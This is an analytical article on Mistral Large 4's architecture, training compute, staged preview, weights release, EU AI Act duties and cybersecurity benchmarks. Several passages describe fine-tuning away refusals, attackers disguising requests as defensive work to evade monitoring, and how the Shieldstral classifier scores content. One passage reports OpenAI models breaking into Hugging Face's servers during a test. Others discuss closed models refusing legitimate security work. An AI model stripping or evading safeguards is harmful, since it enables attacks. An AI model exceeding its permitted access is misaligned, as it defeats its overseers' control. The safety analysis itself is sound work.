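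Compressing the cache does not reduce the number of comparisons. A text four times as long takes about sixteen times as many, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. With Large 3's dimensions, attention would need about 4 trillion operations for each new token at the end of a million-token text, some 40 times the 98 billion that Large 4 needs for its parameters. Attention would require as many operations as the rest of the model at around 25,000 tokens.

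DeepSeek has since changed its own design to deal with this. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes some layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens and others that reach further back through a compressed version of the text. If Large 4 still uses plain latent attention, its long context needs a manageable amount of memory but still takes a lot of computation. That would also have given Mistral a reason to change the design, so the evidence from Large 3 and Small 4 is suggestive at best. Customers who send the same long document repeatedly can pay less, because Mistral can reuse the stored cache and charges about a tenth of the normal input price when it does.

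### Low, medium and high reasoning

Large 4 can work through a problem in text before it gives its answer. It generates this reasoning one token at a time, just as it does the answer, so the length of the reasoning largely determines how long a request takes. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer takes about 21 times as much computation as generating the answer alone, and the ratio is higher still when it includes the extra computation that attention needs as the text gets longer.

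The released version has three reasoning settings. Mistral recommends low for simple tasks, medium for everyday ones and high, the default, for the hardest. All three use the same weights and the same number of active parameters per token. Low replaces the preview version's "None" setting, which suggests that the released version always does some reasoning. Customers who chose None for immediate replies may want to check how much slower low is.

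Small 4 offered a simpler choice between an instant reply and step-by-step reasoning. The extra settings matter when interpreting test results, because the model may have used far more tokens to reach a score at high than at medium. Mistral also reported that the released version needed 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on one coding benchmark, so the same customer request may now cost less even at the same setting.

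### How much comes from DeepSeek

The comparison of configuration files shows that Large 3 uses DeepSeek V3's architecture with fewer, larger experts. The dimensions ApX lists show that both models also use vectors of 7,168 numbers and a compressed vector of 512.

Large 4 keeps the arrangement of 128 routed experts, four of them active, and one shared expert. The small experts and the shared expert both go back to DeepSeekMoE, and Small 4's code makes it likely that the attention does too. The number of experts alone is weak evidence of a link to DeepSeek, since OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B also uses four of 128. Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both have 49 billion active parameters, but that isn't evidence of a link either, because their total parameter counts differ so much.

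If Large 4 follows DeepSeek, it follows V3 more closely than V4. For V4, besides the new attention, DeepSeek changed the connections that carry a token's vector from one layer to the next. In the first few mixture-of-experts layers, it also replaced the router's choice with a fixed table that assigns experts to each token. Nothing Mistral has announced about Large 4 resembles either change. Large 4 is most likely a larger, sparser Large 3 that still follows a published DeepSeek design.

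Mistral could settle the question by describing the architecture in full. When it launched the preview, it promised to share more about the architecture and its post-training methods as it worked towards releasing the weights, but it did not commit to a formal technical report. Mistral has since published some of the promised material, including further benchmarks and the number of experts, but it is unclear whether it has published a full report. People who download the weights can work out the model's structure from them, but not the reasons for Mistral's choices or the designs it tried and rejected.

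## How and where it was trained

Mistral said in its October announcement that it trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own data centres in Europe. GPUs are chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and Grace Blackwell hardware combines NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with its Grace processor. Nobody can tell from the model's weights where the training happened or how long it took, so what outsiders know about it comes from Mistral and the journalists it briefed.

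How long the training took is less certain. Franzen reported roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs, and the GPU figure is probably the same count rounded up. Deutscher (2026) wrote the same day, in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, that Mistral had not said how long the run took. It is also unclear whether the two months include any of the reinforcement learning, which was still running when the preview opened.

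### The data centres and how Mistral paid for them

Mistral's announcements don't name the site, but the best candidate is a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reported on 30 March that Mistral had borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for it, which would bring the computing equipment there to 44 megawatts. The GB300 belongs to the Grace Blackwell family and the loan came six months before the preview, so the hardware and timing fit. If Mistral did train Large 4 there, it used a little over a quarter of those chips. However, Laurent noted that Mistral had not explained how it would deploy the chips.

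Mistral's phrase "own datacenters" is slightly imprecise for this site. Eclairion, a French company that specialises in densely packed data centres, built it, and Mistral borrowed the money for the chips. The lenders were five French banks (the state investment bank Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, La Banque Postale and Natixis), HSBC, which is also a Mistral customer, and Japan's MUFG.

The loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, presumably including servers and networking. At that price, 3,800 GPUs cost about $230 million. If the hardware lasts four years, two months of training used up roughly $9 million of its value. That excludes electricity, salaries and the experiments before the final run, and the experiments may well have cost more than the run itself.

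IntuitionLabs also mentions a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. A second site would explain why Mistral writes "datacenters" in the plural. Most of the run probably still took place in one building, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and splitting them between distant sites slows the run down.

Mistral has since raised €3 billion for training compute and infrastructure, according to Stegmüller in *Mistral AI*. The round valued the company at more than €21 billion, up from about €11.7 billion at its previous round. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile Large 4* calls the model the company's first major result since the new round. The dates are right, but the new money probably paid for little of the training, because the March loan had already covered the chips. It should matter more for later models. Mistral is aiming for one gigawatt of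 capacity by 2030, more than 20 times the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

### How much computing it took

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. Mistral has not published that total for Large 4, so the following is an outside estimate based on its GPU count and Franzen's duration:

compute = GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × time

= 3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (60 × 86,400)

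≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

- Peak speed is the number of operations a Blackwell GPU can do per second, on paper, with 16-bit numbers.
- Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful calculation. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another.
- Time is 60 days, converted into seconds.

Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers, because Mistral has not disclosed it. The assumed 35% is based on other companies' training runs. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in 2024. Mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilisation because of the traffic between chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.7 million GPU-hours for V3's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that implies about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak.

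The table shows how much the result varies. Its last column gives the most tokens Mistral could have trained on with that much computing power.

| Utilisation | Compute (operations) | Most tokens possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 34 trillion |
| 35% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 59 trillion |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 84 trillion |

Only the lowest estimate falls below 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European law attaches extra duties to a model.

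Lower-precision arithmetic could raise these figures. Blackwell GPUs work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so at 35% of the 8-bit peak the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁵. That doubling is closer to an upper limit than a likely value, because developers keep the more delicate calculations in 16 bits and moving data between chips doesn't speed up as much. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits and still achieved only the 35% of 16-bit peak mentioned above.

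Deutscher takes the 3,800 to be units with two GPUs each, which would also double the estimate. But Mistral calls them "GPUs", and the numbers for Bruyères-le-Châtel suggest that it means single ones. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the 13,800 chips for that site would need about 50 megawatts if they were pairs, which is more than the site has, and about 25 if they were single GPUs. If Mistral counts the same way in both announcements, as it probably does, Large 4's GPUs drew about 7 megawatts.

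The estimated total is proportional to the training duration. If "roughly two months" meant 45 days, the middle estimate drops to 1.3 × 10²⁵, and if it meant 75 days, it rises to 2.2 × 10²⁵. Considering all the uncertainties, a total between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ seems reasonable.

### What it learned from

The token figures in the table come from dividing the training compute by the operations needed for each token, calculated as six per active parameter. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. With 49 billion active parameters, each token takes 294 billion operations, so 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 59 trillion tokens.

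The real number of training tokens is probably below 59 trillion. The division ignores attention, which would add about a sixth to the computation if Mistral trained mostly on texts of 8,000 tokens, and much more during the stage in which the model learned to handle long texts. The two months also include time lost to breakdowns and restarts, and any reinforcement learning done in that period. Good text is also in limited supply. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B were each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Mistral could have reached 59 trillion by repeating texts or using models to write new ones, but 20 to 40 trillion seems more likely.

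The only thing Mistral has disclosed about the content of those tokens is that a significant share was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages, including all the official languages of the European Union. Deutscher reported this as the model being able to answer questions in more than 160 languages, but Mistral didn't claim that in its announcement. A language can appear in the training data in amounts too small for the model to learn it well, and Mistral gives no breakdown.

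The list of what Mistral has left out is longer:

- the number of tokens, and how many of them were repeats
- the sources, such as websites, books, code and licensed archives
- the share of each language
- how much of the text other AI models wrote, and which models
- what client companies contributed
- the total compute and the precision of the arithmetic

Mistral also said little about how it trained Large 3. The European Open Source AI Index, which records the openness of AI models, lists no training code for Large 3 and no information on its pretraining or fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the type of data and the methods used to collect and label it as "Undisclosed".

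For the released version, Mistral advertises a "clear lineage from inception to release". Customers cannot trace the data, so this can only refer to where the training took place and which weights it started from. A model trained from scratch can also still learn from text that other models produced. Answers from Chinese models could explain why Large 4 refused questions about Tiananmen when Mendès France asked them in Chinese, but Mistral may simply have collected Chinese web pages that censors had already filtered. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the list of sources.

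### Next to other training runs

Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 GPUs, which are from an earlier NVIDIA generation. For Large 4 it used about a quarter more chips, but each Blackwell GPU is about two and a half times as fast, so the cluster's peak speed more than tripled. Mistral hasn't said how long it trained Large 3, so the two models' total training compute can't be compared.

The Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 each took a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the same six-operations rule. Large 4's estimate is more than five times that, but both models are much older, and their successors have probably closed much of the gap.

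In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 GPUs and put the total computation at 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, more than twice the middle estimate for Large 4. The same year, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs, with about ten times the peak speed of the hardware behind Large 4. These figures support Mistral's argument, reported by Franzen, that its cluster is modest beside those of the large American laboratories. Franzen adds that exact comparisons are difficult because competitors don't publish complete, comparable figures.

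To demonstrate efficiency, Mistral would have to show that it reached the same ability as a rival with less computing, because a small cluster isn't evidence of efficiency by itself. The best comparison would be with the Chinese open models that score higher.

### Reinforcement learning and Mistral Forge

After pretraining, Mistral used reinforcement learning, a stage it has been more open about. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a coding rollout, for example, the model edits a faulty program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage, and tests then check whether the repair works. According to Deutscher, Mistral's software assembles rollouts from a library of parts, including sandboxes, a web search engine and tests, and runs tens of thousands of rollouts in parallel.

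One rollout may finish in a minute while another takes hours, and if training had to wait for the slowest, most of the chips would sit idle. Mistral therefore ran rollouts and training asynchronously. Some machines kept producing rollouts while others updated the weights using those already finished, and the rollout machines picked up the newer weights as they went. This meant some rollouts came from a slightly older model than the one being trained, so the training method had to correct for the difference.

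The rollouts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral trained on just under half of them, about 16 billion. Discarding that much is normal, because comparing attempts at a task teaches the model nothing when they all succeed or all fail. Generating and training on these tokens takes around 8 × 10²¹ operations each day, not counting attention. Three weeks at that pace adds up to about 1% of the estimate for the whole run. Attention could double or triple that figure, since agents build up long texts. Reinforcement learning takes a much larger share of the machines' time than of the operations, because generating tokens one after another leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

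Mistral says Large 4 uses the same training, customisation and reinforcement-learning environment that it sells as Mistral Forge, a product for companies that want to adapt models to their own work. In principle, a bank could write its own tasks and tests and continue training Large 4 from where Mistral stopped. Mistral plans to do much the same to build a new generation of specialised models from Large 4. The statement is partly an advertisement for Forge, but it does mean Mistral has tested the product on a model with a trillion parameters. Customers get the software, but not necessarily the tasks Mistral trained on.

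Mistral also says it worked closely with large companies "to train ML4", in fields including finance, manufacturing, shipping and pharmaceuticals, but it doesn't say what they supplied. Tasks and expert judgements would be fairly harmless, but internal documents would be riskier, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data and anyone can now download this one. Mistral's standard contract lets it train on some customers' data unless they opt out, but the announcement doesn't connect that clause with Large 4.

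MiniMax, a Chinese developer, uses the name Forge for an unrelated system. Its *Forge V2.0* (2026), published on 4 December, describes reinforcement learning for a model of 3 trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Both numbers are nearly three times Mistral's. The difference in speed between the clusters may be smaller, since American export rules have kept many Chinese companies from buying NVIDIA's fastest chips.

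### Three more weeks

According to Franzen, chief scientist Guillaume Lample expected on 6 October that the model would improve as reinforcement learning concluded and Mistral expanded its training capacity. By 29 October Mistral had trained for three more weeks and wrote that gains "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation". Saturation is the point at which further training stops improving a model.

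The published results don't establish either half of that sentence. Showing that gains are accelerating takes at least three measurements, because the second improvement has to be compared with the first, but Mistral has published scores for only two versions. Those scores also disagree. One coding benchmark rose by 13 percentage points, while the Coding Agent Index fell from 49.8% to 48%, possibly because the test had changed in between. Maier calls the statement a forecast rather than a result.

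The forecast is plausible, though. If the extra weeks used only a few percent of the whole run's computing, Mistral can do far more of the same. The harder part may be finding new tasks that are difficult enough and that a test can score reliably.

Further gains are also likely to take more computing. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart in which scores rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computing used for reinforcement learning. On such a curve, scores keep rising, but each equal gain takes several times as much training as the one before. If Large 4 follows the same pattern, another three weeks at the October pace would improve it less than the first three did, and Mistral would need the larger clusters it is now paying for to keep improving the model at the same rate.

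## The moderated preview and the release of the weights

During those last three weeks of training, outsiders were already using Large 4 through Mistral's API, where the company could watch the requests and block some of them. Since Mistral published the weights, people have been able to run the model where the company cannot see what they do with it.

### Two tiers of access

The preview had two groups of users. Members of the public got the model with moderation, meaning checks that block or alter certain requests or answers. Cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities got what Mistral called "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Mistral wanted them to red-team it, which means trying to make it do harm or fail, and to do so in real-world settings. (Nolan later described the whole preview as limited to select partners, but that fits only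 the second group.)

It isn't clear how the same model can have expanded capabilities, but the simplest explanation is that moderation had been blocking some of what it could do. Mistral may also have given these users extra tools or changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each request. It is less likely that they used slightly different weights. The testers' findings are a better guide to the public release if Mistral only removed a filter than if it gave them special weights.

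Anthropic had used a stricter version of this approach in April. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Mistral gave the public access at the same time as defenders and relied on moderation to prevent the worst uses.

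Mistral's usage policy also forbade customers to compromise anyone else's security, for instance by creating malware or exploiting vulnerabilities, and to circumvent safety filters. This is according to a May 2026 excerpt kept by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Red-teamers do some of these things as part of their job, so those in the second group presumably worked under separate agreements.

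### What Mistral gives up by publishing the weights

A provider that keeps a model behind an API can act on the misuse it sees. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations in which people misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case Anthropic disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

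Mistral had the same options during the preview, which zero data retention did not cover. The table compares Mistral's control over its own API with its control over copies that other people run.

| Action | On Mistral's API | On other people's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Watch requests and answers | Yes, unless the customer has zero retention | No |
| Block a user | Yes | No |
| Add or change a filter | Yes, at any time | No, the operator decides |
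| Retrain the model | Yes, for every customer at once | Mistral can publish a new version, but the old one still works |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No |
| Warn the authorities about an attack | Yes | Only if it hears of the attack some other way |

Mistral still serves Large 4 through its API, where it keeps all the powers in the middle column. Those powers are much less effective than before, because a user Mistral blocks can download the weights and run them on a rented server. The model takes up about a terabyte, which is too large for most people's own computers. Its size keeps out casual users but not a well-funded criminal group.

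Downloaded copies of Large 4 do keep one safeguard, because Mistral trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests. But anyone with a copy can train that behaviour away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has 70 billion parameters, with a single GPU and less than $200. They kept the cost low by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Large 4 is fifteen times the size, so the same method would need more hardware.

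### Whether the filter was Shieldstral

Mistral had a suitable filter, Shieldstral, which it released in August. Shieldstral is a safety classifier, a small model with 3 billion parameters that judges content instead of answering requests. Its weights are open under Apache 2.0, and it runs on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory.

As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains, the operator gives the classifier three things: instructions on how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes physical violence, and the content itself. The content can be a request, an answer, both together, or an image. Shieldstral calculates a raw score for "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a single number between 0 and 1:

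score = exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)]

If the raw score for "yes" is 2 points higher than the score for "no", the result is 0.88. The operator chooses the threshold. The operator of a public service might block everything above 0.5, while the operator of a service for vetted security researchers might block only what scores above 0.95, or ask a narrower question. Most such classifiers have a fixed list of harms in their weights and must be retrained to change it, whereas Shieldstral's operator can rewrite the question.

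Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of similar texts in which each text broke a different but closely related rule. This was meant to teach it the boundary between rules rather than a set of labels.

There is no evidence that Mistral used Shieldstral for Large 4. It published the classifier two months before the preview without linking the two, and when it launched the preview, it mentioned moderation without naming a filter. Shieldstral would suit a preview with two levels of moderation very well, and Mistral gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. But Mistral could as easily have used another classifier, or several. People who run the released version can add Shieldstral themselves, though those who most need a filter are unlikely to install it.

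### What three weeks could and could not find

Three weeks is long enough to find common problems. Within days, thousands of people try the well-known tricks for getting around refusals, and security firms can quickly tell whether a model finds real bugs and whether it refuses ordinary defensive work.

Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose that one request in 100,000 gets past the safeguards. Testers who send 10,000 different requests have roughly a 10% chance of seeing it happen even once:

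1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

An attacker who has the weights can send a million requests on a private machine and will almost certainly find one that works. On the API, Mistral might notice such an attempt and fix the weakness. The preview also couldn't show what people would do with the weights, since nobody outside Mistral had them. Testers never saw a version without refusals unless Mistral retrained the model for them or let them do it. Patient attackers had no reason to reveal themselves during the preview, because they knew the weights were coming at the end of the month and anything they tried earlier would have run on Mistral's servers.

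The model also changed during the tests, which is a more basic problem. Its score on one coding benchmark rose sharply, and finding and fixing software flaws takes the same skills. Mistral has not said whether the testers received newer versions as training went on, or how long anyone tested the final one. If the testers had only the 6 October version, nobody outside the company red-teamed the model that Mistral released.

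### What Mistral says it found

Mistral noticed that Large 4 could potentially help people carry out real attacks, according to *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release. In the traffic that Mistral monitored, users tried to attack live targets and the model refused. Mistral said it would keep refining the safeguards.

This is reassuring about the crudest cases, in which a user names a live target and asks for an attack on it. A more careful attacker asks the model to reproduce a flaw in a widely used program, then uses the result elsewhere. Defenders make the same request, and Mistral advertises that the model will handle it. Monitoring would often fail to tell attackers from defenders, so the refusals Mistral saw are poor evidence about the misuse it may have missed. Mistral does not appear to have published how many attempts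 there were, whether they came from a few accounts or many, or whether it blocked them or told the authorities.

Mistral also responded by planning a separate variant of the model for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability analysis and imitating real attackers' methods. Antipov reports that only vetted corporate partners will get it, and that they may use it only on their own systems or on systems whose owners have explicitly agreed.

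The first named partner was Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company would begin with penetration tests and technical audits. It would then try the variant on investigations after an attack, where the model could help analyse traces and reconstruct what the intruders did. Orange plans to control who has access, log what the model does and leave critical actions to human experts. Neither company gave a date for the resulting services. There is no sign that Orange took part in the red-teaming earlier that month.

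The two tiers remained after the preview, but they now protect less. Vetting controls who gets Mistral's additional training and support, but not who gets the general model, which a skilled group could adapt for attacks without Mistral's approval.

### Who took part

Reuters' *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) reported that governments and corporate users had tested the preview and that their testing had helped improve the model's performance. Mistral does not appear to have named any of the governments or state authorities, and none has published results.

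Mistral did name Booz Allen, an American consultancy that does a lot of work for the US government. In a statement that Mistral published with the release, Booz Allen said it had tried Large 4 on an internal benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and that the model matched the recall of other leading cyber models at an attractive cost. Recall is the share of real flaws that a model finds, so a model that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall and be useless. The result means little without the number of false alarms, and the statement gave no figures for recall or false alarms.

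The statement is also about how useful the model is. On 6 October Mistral promised red-teaming, but three weeks later it described its work with security vendors as testing the model's strengths in reproducing and patching vulnerabilities. The vendors may well have done both kinds of testing, but Mistral has published only praise for the model.

### From "end of the month" to 29 October

Mistral's announcement promised the weights only for the end of the month. The date of Tuesday 27 October came from the press, and journalists probably got it from a Mistral briefing. Boero (2026), in *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*, put it in the headline on the day the preview opened, three weeks before the release date.

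Le Recul found on 9 October that Mistral's documentation still listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon", where the previous model's entry had "Apache 2.0". The Hugging Face listing at first read "Upcoming release". For most of October, then, people were calling Large 4 an open model when nobody could download it or read its licence terms.

Mistral announced the weights on Thursday 29 October, and Nolan and Reuters both reported that day that anyone could download the model. It is unclear whether the files appeared at the same moment as the announcement, but they were released, because Unsloth could not have made its converted version without them. Mistral has given no reason for the two extra days. It may have wanted a little more training, had trouble uploading a terabyte of files, or never regarded the 27th as a firm date.

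### The case for staging, and against it

Mistral argues for releasing the weights mostly because it would help defenders. A closed model may refuse legitimate security work that resembles an attack, and its provider may limit how much a customer can use it or cut off access in the middle of an emergency. Nolan gives an example from July. After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but those refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai.

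Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026) reports that Mistral's Pierre Stock wants as many people as possible to have defensive tools as soon as possible, which he thinks will make everyone's systems stronger. He also said that Mistral did not want to scare people about AI agents getting out of control and considered the problem solvable.

The weak point in this argument is timing. A capable model can find a flaw in minutes or hours, but organisations can take months to install the repair, and some never do. An attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, so if attackers and defenders get the same tool on the same day, the attackers may benefit first.

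Staging is meant to deal with this by giving defenders a head start, but three weeks is short, and the defenders had only the weaker preview version. The small delay did give Mistral time to reconsider the release. Stock's reasoning counts against even that delay, since hospitals and banks could not run the model on their own systems until they had the weights.

Chinese open-weight models also weaken the case for holding back the weights. Two of them scored higher than Large 4 on the cybersecurity index that Mistral cites, so an attacker who wanted such a model already had better options. This is a good argument for releasing Large 4, but any developer slightly behind the leader can make it, and the leader can argue that its competitors are close behind.

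Mistral's decision to promise the weights by the end of October, before the tests had produced any results, seems the hardest to defend. It also published no list of findings that would have made it delay the release. A company can still run useful tests with a deadline already set, and fix the problems they find. But customers, investors and the press were all expecting the weights, so a tester with bad news would have had to persuade Mistral to disappoint them.

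### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act may have required some of this testing. It puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying a model through an API counts as putting it on the market, so Mistral's duties for Large 4 probably began with the preview rather than the release of the weights.

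Every supplier of such a model has to do four things:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, a supplier has to release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify, because companies that want to offer it as a service need a separate licence from Mistral. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that kind of condition rules out the exemption.

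The last two duties apply whatever the licence. The training summary could be awkward for Mistral. In December 2025 the *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave Mistral zero for explaining how it acquires data, and quoted its help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The Act requires a summary, not the datasets, so Mistral can comply and still keep most details secret, but it must disclose something about its training data.

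Larger models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for Large 4 is between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵, so it is probably over the line. Mistral knows the exact figure. A company that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model is an exception, but until the Commission agrees it has to:

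- evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to these models, even under a fully free licence. Publishing the weights makes the last duty largely pointless as protection against theft, and makes the third difficult to fulfil. Mistral can watch for incidents on its own API, but for downloaded copies it depends on reports from victims, researchers or the police.

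In 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out how companies can meet these duties. To reduce risk, the code suggests limiting API access to vetted users at first and holding back the weights. Mistral's preview did a version of both. Signatories also promise to write a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk.

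Mistral does not appear to have published a safety framework or a risk report for Large 4. It may have sent both to the AI Office, since the code requires public summaries only where they would help to assess or reduce the risk. But Mistral had made a broader promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it and fifteen other AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. It appears to have missed that deadline. Large 4's model card is not a substitute for an account of what the red-teamers tried and what they got the model to do.

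## What it can do in cybersecurity, and what it refuses

Mistral's strongest claims for Large 4 are about cybersecurity, where a model's score depends on its willingness to do a task as well as its skill. For the preview version, Mistral reported 82% on a test of reproducing and repairing real flaws, and 93% on Cybench, an older set of exercises. For the released version, it reported that the model scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index and refused 96.6% of malicious requests.

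### Finding, proving and repairing flaws

The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 25 September, measures how well a model can support a company's own security team. The model receives a program's source code and has to find flaws, show that they are real, and repair them without breaking anything else. No task asks for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack a system. The index combines three tests:

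- **CWE-Bench-AA**, from the company Collinear AI, has 120 tasks. The model looks for a vulnerability in a described area of a real open-source project and then patches it. The tasks cover every category of the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of security risks in web applications.
- **DeepsecBench-AA**, from the cloud company Vercel, only asks the model to find vulnerabilities. Its score depends on how well its findings match a list that experts have verified.
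- **CyberGym-E2E-AA**, from the research centre Berkeley RDI, has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project written in C or C++. The model has to discover, reproduce and patch a memory-safety flaw.

A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved for a piece of data. For example, a file might be labeled as containing 100 numbers but contain 200. If the program reserves room for 100 and copies all 200, the extra numbers overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and the program may crash. To reproduce the flaw, the model writes a file that reliably triggers the crash. To repair it, the model changes the source code so that the same file does no harm and the program still works.

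The 131 tasks come from a collection of 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 projects. *CyberGym-E2E*, the paper that introduced the collection, criticises earlier tests as too small, too artificial or limited to part of an expert's work. But developers have usually published fixes for real vulnerabilities, so a model may have seen some of those fixes in training. Collinear AI and Vercel reduce this risk in the other two tests by keeping their tasks private.

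Memory flaws are also just one part of security work. Vals AI, another evaluator, runs a similar test called CyberBench and notes that most of its tasks leave out web applications, identity systems, malware analysis and network intrusion. The Cyber Index covers web applications in its other two tests, but doesn't yet cover responding to an attack in progress.

### Third in Mistral's own chart

Mistral's release announcement compares the released version of Large 4 with six other open-weight models on the Cyber Index:

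| Model | Cyber Index |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% |
| Large 4 (released version) | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% |

According to the summary at the top of the same announcement, Large 4 leads open-weight benchmarks in "defensive security", but the chart contradicts this. The main text claims first place only for coding and describes "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity since the preview.

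The one-point lead over GLM-5.3 Flash is too small to mean much. The five- and six-point gaps to the two leaders are more substantial, and Mistral could not claim the lead from these results even if a second run narrowed them. On the day of the preview, Mistral made the more defensible claim that Large 4 was among the top five models in the world on the index and far ahead of open-weight models from outside China. The released version is 17 points ahead of Beam, the only other Western model in the chart.

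LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that Artificial Analysis' revised tests supported Mistral's statements about cybersecurity but exposed weaknesses in programming. That is fair if it means Large 4 is one of the stronger models for cybersecurity. IBM and NVIDIA advised Artificial Analysis on the scope and method of the index, and NVIDIA is an investor in Mistral. But NVIDIA also supplies many of Mistral's competitors, and two Chinese models lead the index, so there is little reason to suspect it favours Mistral.

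### Why the 82% needs care

The preview scored 82% on a test in which, according to Mistral, a model must reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Only CyberGym-E2E-AA fits that description. A score of 82% is about 107 of its 131 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, the margin of error would be between six and seven points in either direction.

Mistral calls this the highest score of any model, and explains in the next paragraph why some of the strongest competitors did so badly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. A model's score on such a test is the product of two things:

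score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

A model that attempts 2% of the tasks and solves every one of them scores 2%. Large 4 must have attempted at least 82% to get its score. The ranking therefore shows which model will do this work on request, but not which would do it best if all of them attempted every task. Maier likewise calls the result partly a measure of refusal policy.

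A security team can reasonably care more about whether a model complies than how skilled it is, since a skilled model that refuses is no use to it. But Anthropic or OpenAI could erase a lead based on fewer refusals by relaxing a filter for approved customers, without improving their models. Moderation could also affect Large 4's own score, and it is unclear which of the preview's two tiers produced the 82%.

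Refusals affect the overall index too. If the index weights its three tests equally, a closed model that scored zero on this one and 70% on each of the others would score 47% overall, below Large 4's 51%. Artificial Analysis's own charts show "safety blocks" separately from successes, so readers can see when a low score comes from refusals. Mistral's chart shows only successes, which makes it hard to interpret GLM-5.3's result, 14 points below GLM-5.3 Flash's.

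With equal weights, it is also possible to estimate how Large 4 did on the rest of the index. If the released version still scores about 82% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, it must average about 36% on the other two tests to reach 51% overall:

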